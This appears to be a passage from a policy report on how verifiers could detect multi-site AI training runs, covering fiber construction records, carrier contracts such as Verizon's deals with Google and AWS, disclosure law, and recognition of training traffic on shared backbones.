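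Researchers have less data in some other countries. *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (2026) assumes that cables on land follow major roads and railways, because it had no data on the exact position of fibers and conduits. The researchers also couldn't find a network map for TPG, the provider with the second-largest market share, so they treated it as using the network of Vocus, which bought TPG's fiber in 2025.

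Australia is a mild example, because most of its large providers publish maps. If a country kept both its permits and its network maps secret, a foreign verifier would have to rely on satellite images of trenches and amplifier buildings, or on cooperation from the government or the operator. The country's own government would be in a much better position, since its agencies issue the permits. The U.S. government may have a similar advantage. Paul Barford, one of the *InterTubes* researchers, thinks some government agencies probably have unpublished fiber maps.

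### Why the cost doesn't deter a large builder

Epoch AI estimates that the 4,800 km network in its 10-gigawatt example would cost $410 million, with about $290 million for the cable and its installation and $120 million for switches at the 23 sites. The installation rate of about $53,000 per kilometer comes from an industry report's median of $16.25 per foot for underground work. Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, so the network would add less than half a percent to that cost.

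The same is true of a single route. TelecomDrive's *Zayo Levels Up Its AI-Ready Infrastructure with New Routes* describes a 385-mile (620 km) line that Zayo is building between Chicago and Columbus. At Epoch AI's rate, installing it would cost about $33 million. That is the price of 11 racks of AI chips, less than 1% of the racks at the smallest site in the example.

Epoch AI's estimate is rough and leaves out amplifiers, which Epoch AI expects to add $500 to $1,000 per kilometer. With amplifier sites 80 km apart, that is at most $80,000 per site, which seems low for a building with its own power supply. But even at ten times that price, the amplifiers would add less than $50 million.

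The fiber itself can also cost more than in the example, because carriers now lay much larger cables. Zayo's chief executive, Steve Smith, told Fierce Network that the company installs at least 1,728 strands on popular routes (*Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new 'monster' customer*). At Epoch AI's price of $57 per pair per kilometer, that much fiber costs about $49,000 per kilometer, nearly as much as the installation. On these assumptions, the 3,000 miles of new routes in Zayo's program would cost about $500 million. Zayo declined to give the actual figure.

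Carriers disagree about whether new routes are worth building. The chief financial officer of Lumen, a Zayo competitor, told Fierce Network that "the economics stink" and that Lumen had walked away from several deals. Zayo calls its own program good business. The two companies may have been offered different terms, but both are carriers, which have to earn back the cost of a route by selling fiber. An AI company can treat the same cost as a small addition to the price of its data centers. Lumen is nevertheless building a new route from Seattle to Minneapolis, because a partner it won't name has made the project profitable.

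Delay is more likely than cost to deter an AI company from laying new fiber. Zayo's managers described dealing with hundreds of municipalities, along with regulators and contractors, and Epoch AI expects permits for interstate construction to be complicated. A company that wants two sites to train together next year can't wait five years for a new cable, so it has a strong reason to look for existing fiber first. If it lays new cable anyway, the long wait gives a verifier time to notice.

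### Zayo's 8,000 miles and Nvidia

The public knew about several of the routes in Zayo's current program long before it knew who the customer was. In January 2025, Zayo announced more than 5,000 miles of new long-haul routes to serve AI data centers. *Zayo Targets 5K Route Miles of New Longhaul Fiber* (Telecom Ramblings, 2025) lists Las Vegas–Reno, Atlanta–Ashburn and Columbus–Indianapolis among them. These are three of the six new routes in the 8,000-mile program that Zayo announced on April 16, 2026. The other three are Denver–Chicago, Omaha–Chicago and Dallas–Austin.

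In April, Zayo described the anchor customer, whose commitment made the program possible, only as a leading global AI infrastructure partner. It identified the customer as Nvidia on August 6, according to *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026). A verifier could therefore have known half of the new routes by city about 18 months before learning who the main customer was.

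Carriers often announce a route without naming the customer. A notice from JSA describes a 500-mile line between St. Louis and Tulsa with eight amplifier sites, but refers to the customer only as a "hyperscale tenant", meaning one of the largest cloud or AI companies.

The companies describe the purpose of the work broadly. Vladimir Troy, an Nvidia vice president, said in Zayo's August announcement that it would help build "the connectivity backbone the entire ecosystem needs". Zayo's chief product officer, Bill Long, told Fierce Network that Nvidia wanted more fiber in the ground than it would buy itself, so that others could use it. Zayo expects its customers to include cloud companies, AI developers, and businesses in healthcare, finance and manufacturing.

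Training across sites is a plausible use of the new fiber. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* connects the Zayo program to Nvidia's Spectrum-XGS equipment. But the same fiber could carry users' requests to finished models, copies of training data or ordinary business traffic. An analyst can make a better guess by combining construction records with other evidence, as SemiAnalysis did with Microsoft's permits in 2024. The Zayo announcements alone support only the conclusion that Nvidia expects a lot of AI traffic between these cities.

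The announcements also name cities rather than data centers. Zayo chose the corridors partly by looking for places with available power, where it was confident companies would build data centers. Some of the sites that will use this fiber may therefore not exist yet. A verifier would have to wait for the branch cables that connect particular buildings to the main route, and many of those cables will be on private land.

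Nvidia's deal covers 24 Zayo routes, of which six are new and ten are overbuilds. The other eight already had enough capacity for Nvidia to lease fiber without construction, so a verifier who watched only for digging would miss a third of the routes.

Trenching will also become a weaker sign of added capacity as the network grows. According to Smith, the conduits Zayo is installing can eventually hold about 20,000 strands, more than ten times the 1,728 in a typical first cable. Zayo can add the rest later without digging again. Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025) reports that Lumen is already adding fiber this way, using spare conduit from the dot-com boom. A verifier who finds a new conduit should count its potential capacity as well as the cable first installed in it.

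Zayo expects to finish the first of these routes in 2027 and the last by 2030, so for the next few years the program is better evidence of companies' plans than of their current activity.

### Spread Networks

Spread Networks built a fiber line between Chicago and New Jersey for financial traders, who wanted the fastest possible connection between the two markets, and reportedly kept it quiet until 2010. The construction can't have been invisible, though the line is sometimes taken as proof that a company can hide a long-distance cable. The builder would have needed permission from landowners and local governments along the route, and nearby residents could have watched the crews dig. But each of them would have known about only one short stretch. To discover the whole line, someone would have had to combine those pieces of information and notice that they formed a path between two financial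 centers, which is close to what *InterTubes* did for other networks a few years later.

A verifier who pieced the route together might have guessed its purpose from its two ends and unusually direct path. The purpose would have been easier to guess for Spread's route than for an AI link, because traders pay for every millisecond saved, while a synchronized training run with long steps can tolerate a longer route. Finance was also an obvious explanation at the time. In Fierce Network's *What's the status of long-haul network builds in the US?*, the head of another fiber company recalls that builders were laying many routes for financial institutions between 2010 and 2012.

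However, a cable's purpose can change after it is built. Zayo now owns Spread's network and in 2025 advertised a direct connection to it from a new Chicago-to-Minneapolis route for AI data centers.

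## What leases of dark fiber and purchases of wavelengths leave on record

When a company uses fiber that is already in the ground, the main evidence of the link is its contract with the carrier. These contracts are private, and outsiders learn about them mostly from announcements. The announcements of several large US deals give the customer or the route, but not both. The carrier's records should contain both, so access to them would help a verifier a great deal.

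### Four kinds of contract

| Contract | What the customer receives | What the carrier knows | What work remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term right of use | Specific strands, typically for 15 to 20 years | Customer, route, number of strands | Joining the strands, reaching the site, installing the customer's equipment |
| Shorter lease | Specific strands for a few years | The same | The same |
| Wavelength service | One channel of fixed speed | Customer, endpoints, speed | Reaching the site, installing equipment at the ends |
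| Managed private network | Fiber and services designed around the customer's sites | Customer, sites, layout, planned capacity | Anything from new equipment to new routes |

The first two contracts provide dark fiber. The carrier splices the chosen strands into a continuous path, so it knows how many pairs the customer has. It doesn't necessarily know how many wavelengths the customer lights, and the customer can light more wavelengths later without a new contract.

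The size of a dark fiber order is also a poor guide to its purpose. Compute Law Blog reports that long-haul orders averaged 8 to 12 strands (4 to 6 pairs) before the AI boom and that the largest cloud companies now routinely order 12 to 48 pairs per route. The trillion-parameter example needs two pairs without any overlap, so even the older orders would have been enough. The largest order of 2024 was for 864 strands (432 pairs), 3.6 times what Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run would need, but a company could have bought that many just to avoid running short over the next 20 years.

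A wavelength order is more informative than a dark fiber lease because the carrier supplies the equipment and knows the speed of every channel. KT, a South Korean carrier, sells dedicated 800 Gbps lines. The trillion-parameter run would need 84 of them for synchronized training without overlap, but one could be enough with DiLoCo. Any carrier would find it hard to overlook an order for 84 lines, but a single line would look like an ordinary business purchase.

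Compute Law Blog puts purchases of bandwidth between US data centers at 42.4 Tbps of active capacity in 2024, less than the 67 Tbps (84 wavelengths) that this one run would need. The figure can't include the large private networks, since Microsoft put its AI WAN alone at up to 400 Tbps in May 2025. But it suggests that a company running synchronized training without overlap would stand out among buyers of wavelengths, and would probably lease dark fiber instead.

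Carriers learn the most from contracts for managed private networks. Lumen sells these networks as its Private Connectivity Fabric, which combines dedicated dark fiber, custom design and services that the customer can switch on as needed. To design one, Lumen has to know which sites the network will connect and roughly how much traffic to plan for.

Customers often choose between these arrangements based on who they want to run the equipment. Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, told investors that some data center customers want dark fiber so they can handle the electronics themselves, while others want Verizon to do it.

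### The last stretch to the site

A lease can still require digging. An existing long-haul cable may pass many miles from a new data center, and somebody has to build a branch from the cable to the site.

The Fiber Broadband Association's *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025) estimates the length of these branches. From a random point in the United States, it puts the nearest access point to the backbone 19.8 miles away in a straight line, the second nearest 29.8 miles and the third 37.2 miles. Large operators want separate routes out of a site in case one fails, so all three distances matter. Some carriers told the association that connections to rural sites run about 50 miles each. Data centers tend to cluster near existing fiber, so the real distance is often shorter.

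The association expects the United States to add about 92,000 route miles by 2029, of which 77,000 are branches to new data centers and 15,000 are new long-haul routes. A verifier who can't see the lease may therefore still find permits or fresh trenches for the branch. These would show that the site is getting a high-capacity connection, but not which distant site it connects to.

If fiber already reaches both buildings, a carrier can deliver a wavelength quickly. Lumen offers some in 20 business days, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen to acquire Alkira to accelerate its push into multi-cloud*. A new long-haul route takes several years. Carriers report to investors every three months, so a customer could order a wavelength and use it for weeks before the next earnings call. Even then, the carrier would be unlikely to mention a single wavelength.

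### Verizon's contracts with Google and Amazon

Verizon (2026) announced on its July 24, 2026 earnings call that Google had agreed to pay more than $1 billion to connect its data centers with Verizon's dark fiber. Schulman said the deal covered "several of our dark fiber routes", but didn't name them or give the number of strands.

A contract's price is little guide to capacity without the route length, number of strands and term. Two fiber pairs over 10,000 route miles and 20 pairs over 1,000 route miles both come to 20,000 pair-miles, but the second provides ten times the capacity along each route. Financial analysts had a similar problem with Verizon's expected AI deals, which Peter Supino of Wolfe Research described in Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers* (2026) as "lifetime contract values of unknown durations". David Barden of New Street Research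 couldn't tell whether Verizon was mainly building new fiber or reselling what it had.

IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks* (2026) quotes the telecom writer Sebastian Barros as saying that Verizon will use existing fiber where possible and build where necessary. Verizon calls its spending on fiber for data centers "success-based", which Converge Digest's *Verizon Positions AI Connect as New Growth Engine* (2026) takes to mean that it builds only after a customer has committed. If so, a new Verizon route for data centers is good evidence that a customer exists. The absence of new construction is not evidence either way, since Verizon may be using existing fiber.

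Verizon's Schulman said AI companies had moved from linking racks inside a data center to linking data centers so they could make the most of their computing power. That fits multi-site training, but he was describing the whole market, not Google's plans for this fiber.

News reports of Verizon's contracts with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also leave out some of the terms. In November 2025, Verizon said it would build new long-haul routes between AWS data centers to support AI applications, but the companies didn't disclose the price (Reuters, *Verizon, AWS expand tie up with new fiber network to power AI*, 2025). Eleven months later, Verizon announced a deal worth more than $2 billion to provide AWS data centers with high-capacity fiber connections. KSL's report of the deal, *Verizon lifts annual forecasts, signs more than $2 billion AI infrastructure deal*, identified no routes.

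### Contracts at Lumen and Uniti

Lumen had signed nearly $13 billion of private-network contracts by May 2026. Narcisi (2026), in *Lumen CEO*, reports another $700 million in November. Lumen's known customers include Microsoft, AWS, Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic chose Lumen in February 2026 to expand its fiber network across North America. IEEE ComSoc describes an earlier $8.5 billion of these deals as supporting AI model training. That description is unusually specific, but it comes from a trade blog, and it covers several customers at once, so a verifier couldn't tie it to any particular link.

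The customer's name is more useful evidence when the customer is Anthropic than when it is Google. Anthropic develops AI models and has no general cloud business, so its private network probably carries mostly AI work, though not necessarily training.

Lumen links 16 campuses of QTS, which rents its data centers to other companies. A verifier who knows which campuses are linked would still need QTS's tenant records to find out whose chips are there and whether one tenant uses the link to join two campuses.

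In 2021 Uniti, another fiber company, announced a 20-year contract for a dark fiber route with a high strand count between Pittsburgh and Ashburn, Virginia. It identified the buyer only as a very large cloud company.

| Contract | Price | Customer | Endpoints | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, July 2026 | Over $1 billion | Google | Unnamed Google data centers | Connecting data centers |
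| Verizon, November 2025 | Not disclosed | AWS | Unnamed AWS data centers | AI applications |
| Verizon, October 2026 | Over $2 billion | AWS | Unnamed AWS data centers | AI workloads |
| Lumen, February 2026 | Included in the total of nearly $13 billion | Anthropic | "Across North America" | Expanding a fiber network |
| Uniti, 2021 | — | Not named | Pittsburgh and Ashburn | — |

A verifier can sometimes fill a gap by combining announcements. If one carrier names a customer and another describes a route between two of that customer's known sites, this suggests that the customer bought capacity on that route. The evidence is weak for popular routes, such as those into Ashburn, where nearly every large cloud company has a reason to buy fiber.

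### What the law makes carriers disclose

US law requires little disclosure of private fiber contracts on land. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) leaves the price and terms of long-haul fiber to the parties, according to Compute Law Blog. The FCC has declined to apply common-carrier obligations, such as regulated rates and compulsory connections, to backbone networks. No public register lists who leases which strands.

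Securities law requires more disclosure, but its purpose is to inform investors about a company's finances. A listed company must report a material agreement on Form 8-K within four business days, but only if it made the agreement outside the ordinary course of business, and selling fiber is ordinary business for a carrier. Verizon filed an 8-K on June 29, 2026, about a joint venture with the British carrier BT. Less than a month later, it disclosed the Google contract on its earnings call. In the written results published the same day, Verizon (2026) mentioned "AI infrastructure revenue" without naming Google.

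The contract is also small for Verizon, which had revenues of $138.2 billion in 2025. Even if Google paid the whole billion in one year, it would add less than 1%. A smaller carrier might have to file a contract if its business depended substantially on it, but securities rules allow companies to black out some confidential terms. Zayo is privately owned and generally doesn't have to make such filings. The buyer would normally report a lease only as part of a total for leases or purchase commitments.

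Publicly funded leases can leave a better record. A federal program has awarded nearly $980 million for regional fiber, and its grants can pay for leased dark fiber as well as construction. The public breakdown of one award, to the Omaha Tribe of Nebraska, lists 384 miles of new fiber, 100 miles of leased dark fiber and 34 miles of upgrades. AI companies can usually pay for their own links, so grant records will cover few of those links.

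Regulators scrutinize submarine cables much more closely than fiber on land. A 1921 law requires a company to get a license from the FCC before landing a cable in the United States, and the application identifies the owners and landing points. Operators of international cables also report their capacity to the FCC each year. These rules apply directly to the large AI companies, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon control about 71% of the world's undersea fiber capacity, according to Compute Law Blog. But a landing point is a building near a beach, and the fiber from there to a data center falls under the looser rules for land.

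The contrast matters because most of the multi-site runs described so far took place within one country. A government that wanted a similar record of domestic links could ask carriers for the same facts about large leases (the owner, endpoints and capacity) without publishing them.

In China the state controls the three main carriers, so the government can get their contract records without a disclosure law. A foreign verifier depends on what the government and the carriers decide to share. The carriers' published accounts don't solve this because, like Verizon's, they are written for investors and don't need to list individual routes. China's regulator might therefore know more about domestic links than the FCC knows about American ones, while a foreign researcher studying China might know much less than one studying the United States.

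### How much spare fiber exists

The more unused fiber there is, the less often a company has to build. The research firm RVA produced the Fiber Broadband Association's figure of 159 million fiber miles for the US long-haul stock, but it didn't count fibers. It started from an estimate of 95,000 route miles and multiplied:

1. An average of 3.5 carriers on each route gives 332,500 carrier miles.
2. Three conduits per carrier give 997,500 conduit miles.
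3. Fiber in 40% of the conduits gives 399,000 occupied conduit miles.
4. An average of 400 strands per occupied conduit gives 159.6 million fiber miles.

The association acknowledges in its paper that exact data isn't available. An error in any of the multipliers changes the total by the same proportion. For example, the total would be half as large if the average were 200 strands.

RVA's assumptions imply 480 strands per carrier on each route mile, but Zayo averages about 134 across its whole network. If every carrier resembled Zayo, the national stock would be about 45 million fiber miles instead of 160 million. The comparison is imperfect because Zayo's average includes city networks. Still, Zayo's 19.9 million fiber miles and Lumen's 16.6 million intercity fiber miles leave over 120 million of RVA's total for all other carriers. A range of 45 to 160 million seems safer than RVA's single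 figure.

The forecast that the stock of fiber will more than double by 2029 is at least as uncertain. On existing routes, RVA assumes that carriers will pull new cable into 4% of all conduit and replace older cable in another 3%. If carriers pulled new cable into 8% instead of 4%, they would add another 69 million fiber miles. The association also has an interest in a high estimate, because it uses the forecast to argue for easier permits.

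Carriers' plans point to rapid growth. Lumen intends to have 47 million fiber miles by the end of 2028 and 58 million by 2031. Verizon has agreed to buy more than 80 million miles of fiber from the manufacturer Corning between 2027 and 2032, which is half of RVA's estimate for the entire long-haul stock. But Verizon will use that fiber for homes and businesses as well as long-haul routes, and hasn't said how much will go to each. Lightwave's *Verizon takes on $1B dark fiber data center deal with Google* reports that Verizon has more than 500,000 route miles in North America. That is over five times RVA's national figure for long-haul routes, so most of Verizon's network must be other than long-haul.

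RVA's paper doesn't separate lit fiber from unlit. It assumes that 60% of conduits are empty, but those are pipes with no cable in them, which a carrier could fill later but can't lease as dark fiber today. One weak clue comes from a single company, Google. Barros credits it with more than 2 million miles of lit fiber, and Google reports a total of about 6.2 million miles. If the two figures are comparable, about a third of Google's fiber is lit. They may differ in date or method, and Google's spare fiber isn't necessarily available to anyone else.

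For a rough estimate, suppose between a quarter and two-thirds of the national fiber stock is unlit. A quarter of 45 million fiber miles is about 11 million, and two-thirds of 160 million is about 107 million. Spread evenly over 95,000 route miles, the unlit fiber would come to between 59 and 563 pairs on each route.

Even the low end of this wide range is far more than the trillion-parameter run would need. Epoch AI's 120 pairs would fit on the average route only if the stock were well above the low end. Some routes are full despite these averages. A company needs free strands along the whole path between its sites, so one crowded section could force it to build new fiber or take a detour.

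### What a verifier could learn from carriers' books

If a government gave a verifier access to carriers' contracts and order systems, the verifier could list the large AI sites, ask each carrier which strands and wavelengths end at or near them, and join the pieces into paths. The records for each path would include the customer, the starting date and either the number of fiber pairs or the speed of the channels. The verifier could then calculate the most data the sites could exchange and compare it with what a given training run would need.

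A verifier would need records from more than one carrier, because large data centers generally want three or four routes, often from two different carriers, and a long path may combine fiber from several owners. But there are few important customers, with ten buyers accounting for nearly 62% of bandwidth purchases in 2024. Some of those ten were carriers, so the verifier would sometimes have to check a second contract to find the company using the link.

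The search would also have to go back many years, because a company could train a model today over fiber that it leased 15 years ago, before it had any AI business. Microsoft, for example, repurposed older fiber for the AI WAN. Carriers' records don't cover fiber that an AI company owns outright, including any branch it built from its own site to the backbone. Where a company has built such a branch, the carrier's record may end at a junction miles from the data center, and the verifier would need the AI company's records to trace the rest of the path.

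Without the books, a verifier can still establish that an AI company is spending heavily on fiber, and sometimes which carrier supplies it. That helps in deciding where to look. In Verizon's case, the verifier would have known to ask about two customers, Google and AWS, but wouldn't have been able to identify any pair of connected sites.

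## Whether training traffic can be recognized on a shared backbone

A verifier without access to carriers' contracts could try to recognize a training run by its network traffic. The largest synchronized runs need too much capacity to share a network with other customers, so a verifier would probably find their dedicated fiber before detecting their traffic. Low-communication runs may need only a few gigabits per second, about the capacity of an ordinary business connection. Researchers have recognized training from its traffic inside a data center, but nobody seems to have published a test on a shared backbone.

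### Where an observer can measure

The simplest way for a carrier to measure traffic is to count the bits passing through each port on its routers. CESNET's *IP/MPLS backbone utilization* (2026), a public page of the Czech research network, gives these measurements for the link from Prague to the European network GÉANT. On Sunday, February 15, 2026, traffic on the link averaged 11.7 Gbps into Prague and 20.6 Gbps out. These totals don't show who sent the data.

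Flow records are more detailed. A flow is a series of packets between the same two addresses, and its record typically gives the addresses, start time, duration and number of bytes. Routers on busy links often examine only a sample of the packets and summarize a long flow at most once a minute. The records are therefore good for measuring how much data two addresses exchange in an hour, but they can miss bursts that last a fraction of a second.

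Traffic can also be measured at exchange points, where separate networks hand data to each other. DE-CIX (2026) recorded a peak of 19.6 Tbps at its Frankfurt exchange, one of the largest, during a World Cup match in July 2026. Exchange points are a poor place to look for a run like Google's Gemini, because a company that links its own sites has no reason to hand the data to another network. Private backbones bypass the public internet and carry a rising share of international traffic, according to *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (Brodsky, 2026), from the research firm TeleGeography. In 2024, content and cloud companies accounted for almost three-quarters of demand for international bandwidth (TeleGeography, *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps*, 2025). An exchange point might still carry some of the traffic of a run conducted over the internet, like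 Covenant-72B.

The cable entering a data center carries private traffic too, but a verifier would normally need the owner's cooperation or a legal order to tap it. The light in the cable is equally bright whether the link is busy or not, because a long-distance transmitter sends a continuous signal and fills the gaps between data with idle symbols. An inspector could count the wavelengths in use and work out the link's maximum speed, but measuring the actual traffic requires equipment that decodes the signal, or access to the switches inside the building.

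### What encryption hides

Companies usually encrypt data before it leaves a building, so an outsider can't read the gradients. The outsider can still see the amount and timing of the traffic, and often its endpoints. *Whisper Leak* (2025), which studied encrypted replies from 28 language models, showed that classifiers can infer from packet sizes and timing alone whether a conversation is about a chosen sensitive topic. An internet provider or government agency could make the same measurements.

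Those classifiers improved substantially with more examples, and a researcher can generate as many chatbot conversations as the budget allows. A verifier has no comparable collection of traffic from large multi-site training runs, because only a few companies have carried out such runs and they don't publish the traffic.

The type of encryption determines how much an observer can learn about the endpoints. TLS, which protects most web traffic, leaves the internet addresses readable because routers need them to deliver the packets. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes links between AI data center regions that use MACsec, which encrypts everything sent between two neighboring devices, including the internet addresses. Someone tapping such a link could still measure the volume and timing of traffic, and would know from the cable which two places it joins. But gradients, backups and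 copies of training data would all be in the same encrypted stream.

### Petabits, terabits and gigabits

A multi-site run can use anywhere from a few gigabits to several petabits per second of bandwidth. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example needs 6 Pbps between neighboring sites. The trillion-parameter example needs at least 3.2 Tbps if it synchronizes at every step. Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo over links of 2 to 5 Gbps.

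Shared networks cover a similarly wide range. AT&T's network carries an average of one exabyte a day, or about 93 Tbps (Walters and Satterlee, 2025, *AT&T's Daily Data Traffic Tops One Exabyte*). The international carrier Arelion reports 200 Tbps of traffic at the edge of its backbone in *A connectivity milestone*. A single new undersea cable can have more capacity than either of these traffic figures. Meta's *Introducing the Candle Subsea Cable* (2025) describes a planned cable in Asia with 24 fiber pairs and a capacity of 570 Tbps.

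The table compares three training runs with these networks. It mixes traffic with capacity, so the ratios show only the rough scale.

| Shared network | Size | Run needing 6 Pbps | Run needing 3.2 Tbps | Run needing 5 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CESNET link, average leaving Prague | 20.6 Gbps | 291,000 times as much | 155 times as much | 24% |
| DE-CIX Frankfurt, record peak | 19.6 Tbps | 306 times | 16% | 0.03% |
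| AT&T, average traffic | 93 Tbps | 65 times | 3.4% | 0.005% |
| Arelion, traffic at the edge | 200 Tbps | 30 times | 1.6% | 0.003% |
| Candle cable, planned capacity | 570 Tbps | 11 times | 0.6% | 0.0009% |
| All international internet bandwidth | 2,259 Tbps | 2.7 times | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

A run that needs 6 Pbps on each link can't use a carrier's shared backbone. TechRadar's *Europe races Meta and Japan to launch first Petabit-class submarine cable* describes a cable that its developers plan to have ready in early 2029. Even that cable, if it carried one petabit per second, would have only about a sixth of the capacity needed for one link. Some carriers report capacity in petabits, but these figures are totals for whole networks. For example, TeckNexus' *Lumen AI Network Expansion* reports that Lumen added more than 5.9 Pbps across its network in 2025, which doesn't mean that any one route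 can carry that much.

A land cable with enough strands could carry the traffic, but the company would need about 120 fiber pairs to itself. Meta gives larger capacities for its links, 16 to 48 Pbps for each pair of regions, which would take about 313 to 938 fiber pairs at 51.2 Tbps each. A ten-trillion-parameter run without overlap would need 667 Tbps to exchange gradients, and even 16 Pbps is 24 times that.

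Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025) describes one fiber link between data centers as twice the size of the global backbone the company had built over the previous ten years. Meta usually has to lay more fiber for such links. The first ones don't need intermediate amplifier sites, which Meta requires only beyond 150 km. A verifier looking for such a link should start with construction records and fiber counts, since its traffic would never reach a carrier's routers.

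Traffic of a few terabits per second fits on existing long-distance routes. TelecomDrive's *Zayo, Infinera Test 1 Tb/s Transmission on Live North American Network* gives a capacity of 32 Tbps for a 1,391 km link between Sacramento and Salt Lake City, or 64 Tbps with a second band of light. With full overlap, the trillion-parameter run would use a tenth of the 32 Tbps. Without overlap, it would need 67 Tbps, slightly more than the link could carry with both bands.

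A customer would normally lease fiber or buy whole wavelengths for this much traffic, and the carrier would have a record of the transaction. The number of wavelengths is less informative than their total speed. AT&T (2025) gave the current speed of its wavelengths as 400 Gbps and reported a test of 1.6 Tbps on a single wavelength over 296 km. A training run that needed 3.2 Tbps would take eight wavelengths at 400 Gbps but only two at 1.6 Tbps.

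A carrier that sells a wavelength doesn't route the packets on it, so it has no flow records for them. It can tell a verifier that it sold 3.2 Tbps between two data centers, but it usually can't say how much of that capacity the customer uses or when. If the customer sent 3.2 Tbps through the carrier's internet routers, the carrier would almost certainly notice, since that is about a sixth of the record peak traffic at the Frankfurt internet exchange.

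A 5 Gbps flow is far less conspicuous. It would use a twentieth of a 100 Gbps port, the size that Brodsky says now meets most port requirements worldwide. On CESNET's link, it would make up a quarter of the average traffic leaving Prague, but many unrelated transfers could be the same size, so volume alone would give a verifier little reason to suspect training.

National or international traffic totals don't help identify training either. TeleGeography's *Connecting the AI Revolution* concludes that AI-specific demand can't be separated from other use of international bandwidth. Backbone operators told Brodsky that AI had not yet caused a massive surge in public traffic. A March 2026 study that Brodsky cites found that AI traffic on home and mobile connections was growing by 80 to 90% a year but was still negligible compared with video and social media. This AI traffic comes mainly from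 people using AI, so even rapid growth would reveal little about training.

### The rhythm of synchronized training

At the gigabit scale, a verifier would have to rely on the pattern of the traffic. Synchronized training has a distinctive pattern because the sites exchange gradients after every step. In the trillion-parameter example without overlap, the two sites each send 16 terabits at the same time, over about a quarter of a second, then send nothing for five seconds while the chips compute.

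A verifier who could measure one of these bursts could roughly estimate the model's size from it. A 16-terabit burst could come from a model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each, two trillion at 8 bits, or half a trillion at 32 bits. As Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Life of a Token*, traffic also depends on how the company divides the work and arranges the network, details that technical reports on large models often omit. For example, the estimate would be wrong for a run that splits the model's layers between sites.

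Studies of traffic inside data centers suggest that training traffic is unusually regular. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) found that steady states, periods when data flows are stable, made up over 99% of a training run in simulations of dense models, about 97.5% for mixture-of-experts models, and 98.8% in recordings of real training. The paper attributes this to the fixed intervals between exchanges and the repeated use of the same paths.

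According to *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), ordinary cloud traffic is predictable in total but random in its details, whereas the order of the computation determines when each exchange in a training run happens. Traffic on a shared link can still be bursty, although the paper describes cloud traffic as smoother than training traffic. Traffic arriving over CESNET's link peaked at 173 Gbps, about 15 times its average for the day, so a large burst is weak evidence of training. Bursts of equal size in both directions, repeated every few seconds for weeks, would be much stronger evidence, since video and backups mostly flow one way.

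Not every training run has this pattern. *HyGra* (2026) finds that once a pipeline is full, with every machine working on some part of the model, its traffic becomes steady. A data-parallel run that overlaps its exchanges with computation also sends data more evenly. A search for equal traffic in both directions would miss reinforcement learning spread over several sites, where nearly all the data flows one way.

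Recognizing training traffic also depends on the measuring interval. A five-minute average would show the trillion-parameter run as a constant flow of about 3 Tbps, without the bursts.

### Recognizing training jobs from flow records

The most relevant test comes from a cloud platform that rents out chips for training. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, wanted to help its operators find slow training jobs without asking customers about their settings. Their system uses flow records from the switches and never reads the content of the data. It works in three stages:

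1. It groups chips that communicate with each other during a short period, such as one minute. It then uses the known layout of the machines to merge groups that belong to the same job.
2. It divides each pair's traffic into training steps by looking for the longer pauses between them. If the flows within a step are all the same size, it classifies the pair as pipeline parallelism. If the sizes vary, it classifies it as data parallelism.
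3. It marks the end of each training step at the end of the gradient exchange and reconstructs a timeline for each chip.

On a cluster of 2,880 chips, the system found 19 training jobs from one minute of records, and the researchers confirmed the result with the customers. They tested the second stage on five jobs with 1,024 chips each. With one minute of data, it classified 96% of the pairs correctly, and checking the pairs against each other raised this to 100%. In another job with 1,024 chips, the reconstructed timeline differed from the software's logs by no more than 0.3%.

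These results show that volume, timing and addresses can be enough to recognize training and describe it in detail. But every job on the platform was a training job, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would mistake something else for training. The first stage would also fail on a shared backbone, because it assigns any two machines that communicate to the same job. On the internet, that would put a video service and all its viewers in one group.

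Research on classifying other encrypted traffic gives some reason to think that training traffic could be recognized. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) explains how to build classifiers from statistical features of flows, which can still be measured when the traffic is encrypted. It also warns about measurement errors and about tests in which information from the classifier's training examples leaks into the evaluation.

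In *SoK*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) reviewed classifiers intended for encrypted traffic and found that researchers had mistakenly used unencrypted data for most of them because they relied on old datasets. High accuracy on such data is little evidence that a classifier would perform well on a modern network.

Even an accurate classifier could produce too many false alarms. Suppose it recognizes 99% of training flows and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If 10 out of 10,000 large flows on a backbone come from training, it would flag about 10 training flows and 100 others, so a flagged flow would have about a 9% chance of being training traffic. A verifier could still use the flags to decide where to investigate.

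### Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test on two machines

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) compared training directly with inference, in which the same chips run finished models. They were testing a proposed rule that would limit the bandwidth between groups of chips so that a company could run inference but not train large new models. Copies of a model that answer users' questions can work independently, unlike copies in training.

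One estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, is that training requires on the order of 100 gigabytes per second in and out of a group of chips. Inference on a rack of 72 chips needs about 1.4 megabytes per second if each token takes up two bytes, which is roughly 100,000 times less.

The experiment used two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a 100 Gbps Ethernet link. Software on both machines reported the traffic every 15 seconds. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, and ran finished models that produce text, images and video. They also trained the Llama model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps.

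| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Text inference | About 10 kilobytes per second on average |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Ordinary training | About 1 to 3 gigabytes per second on average |
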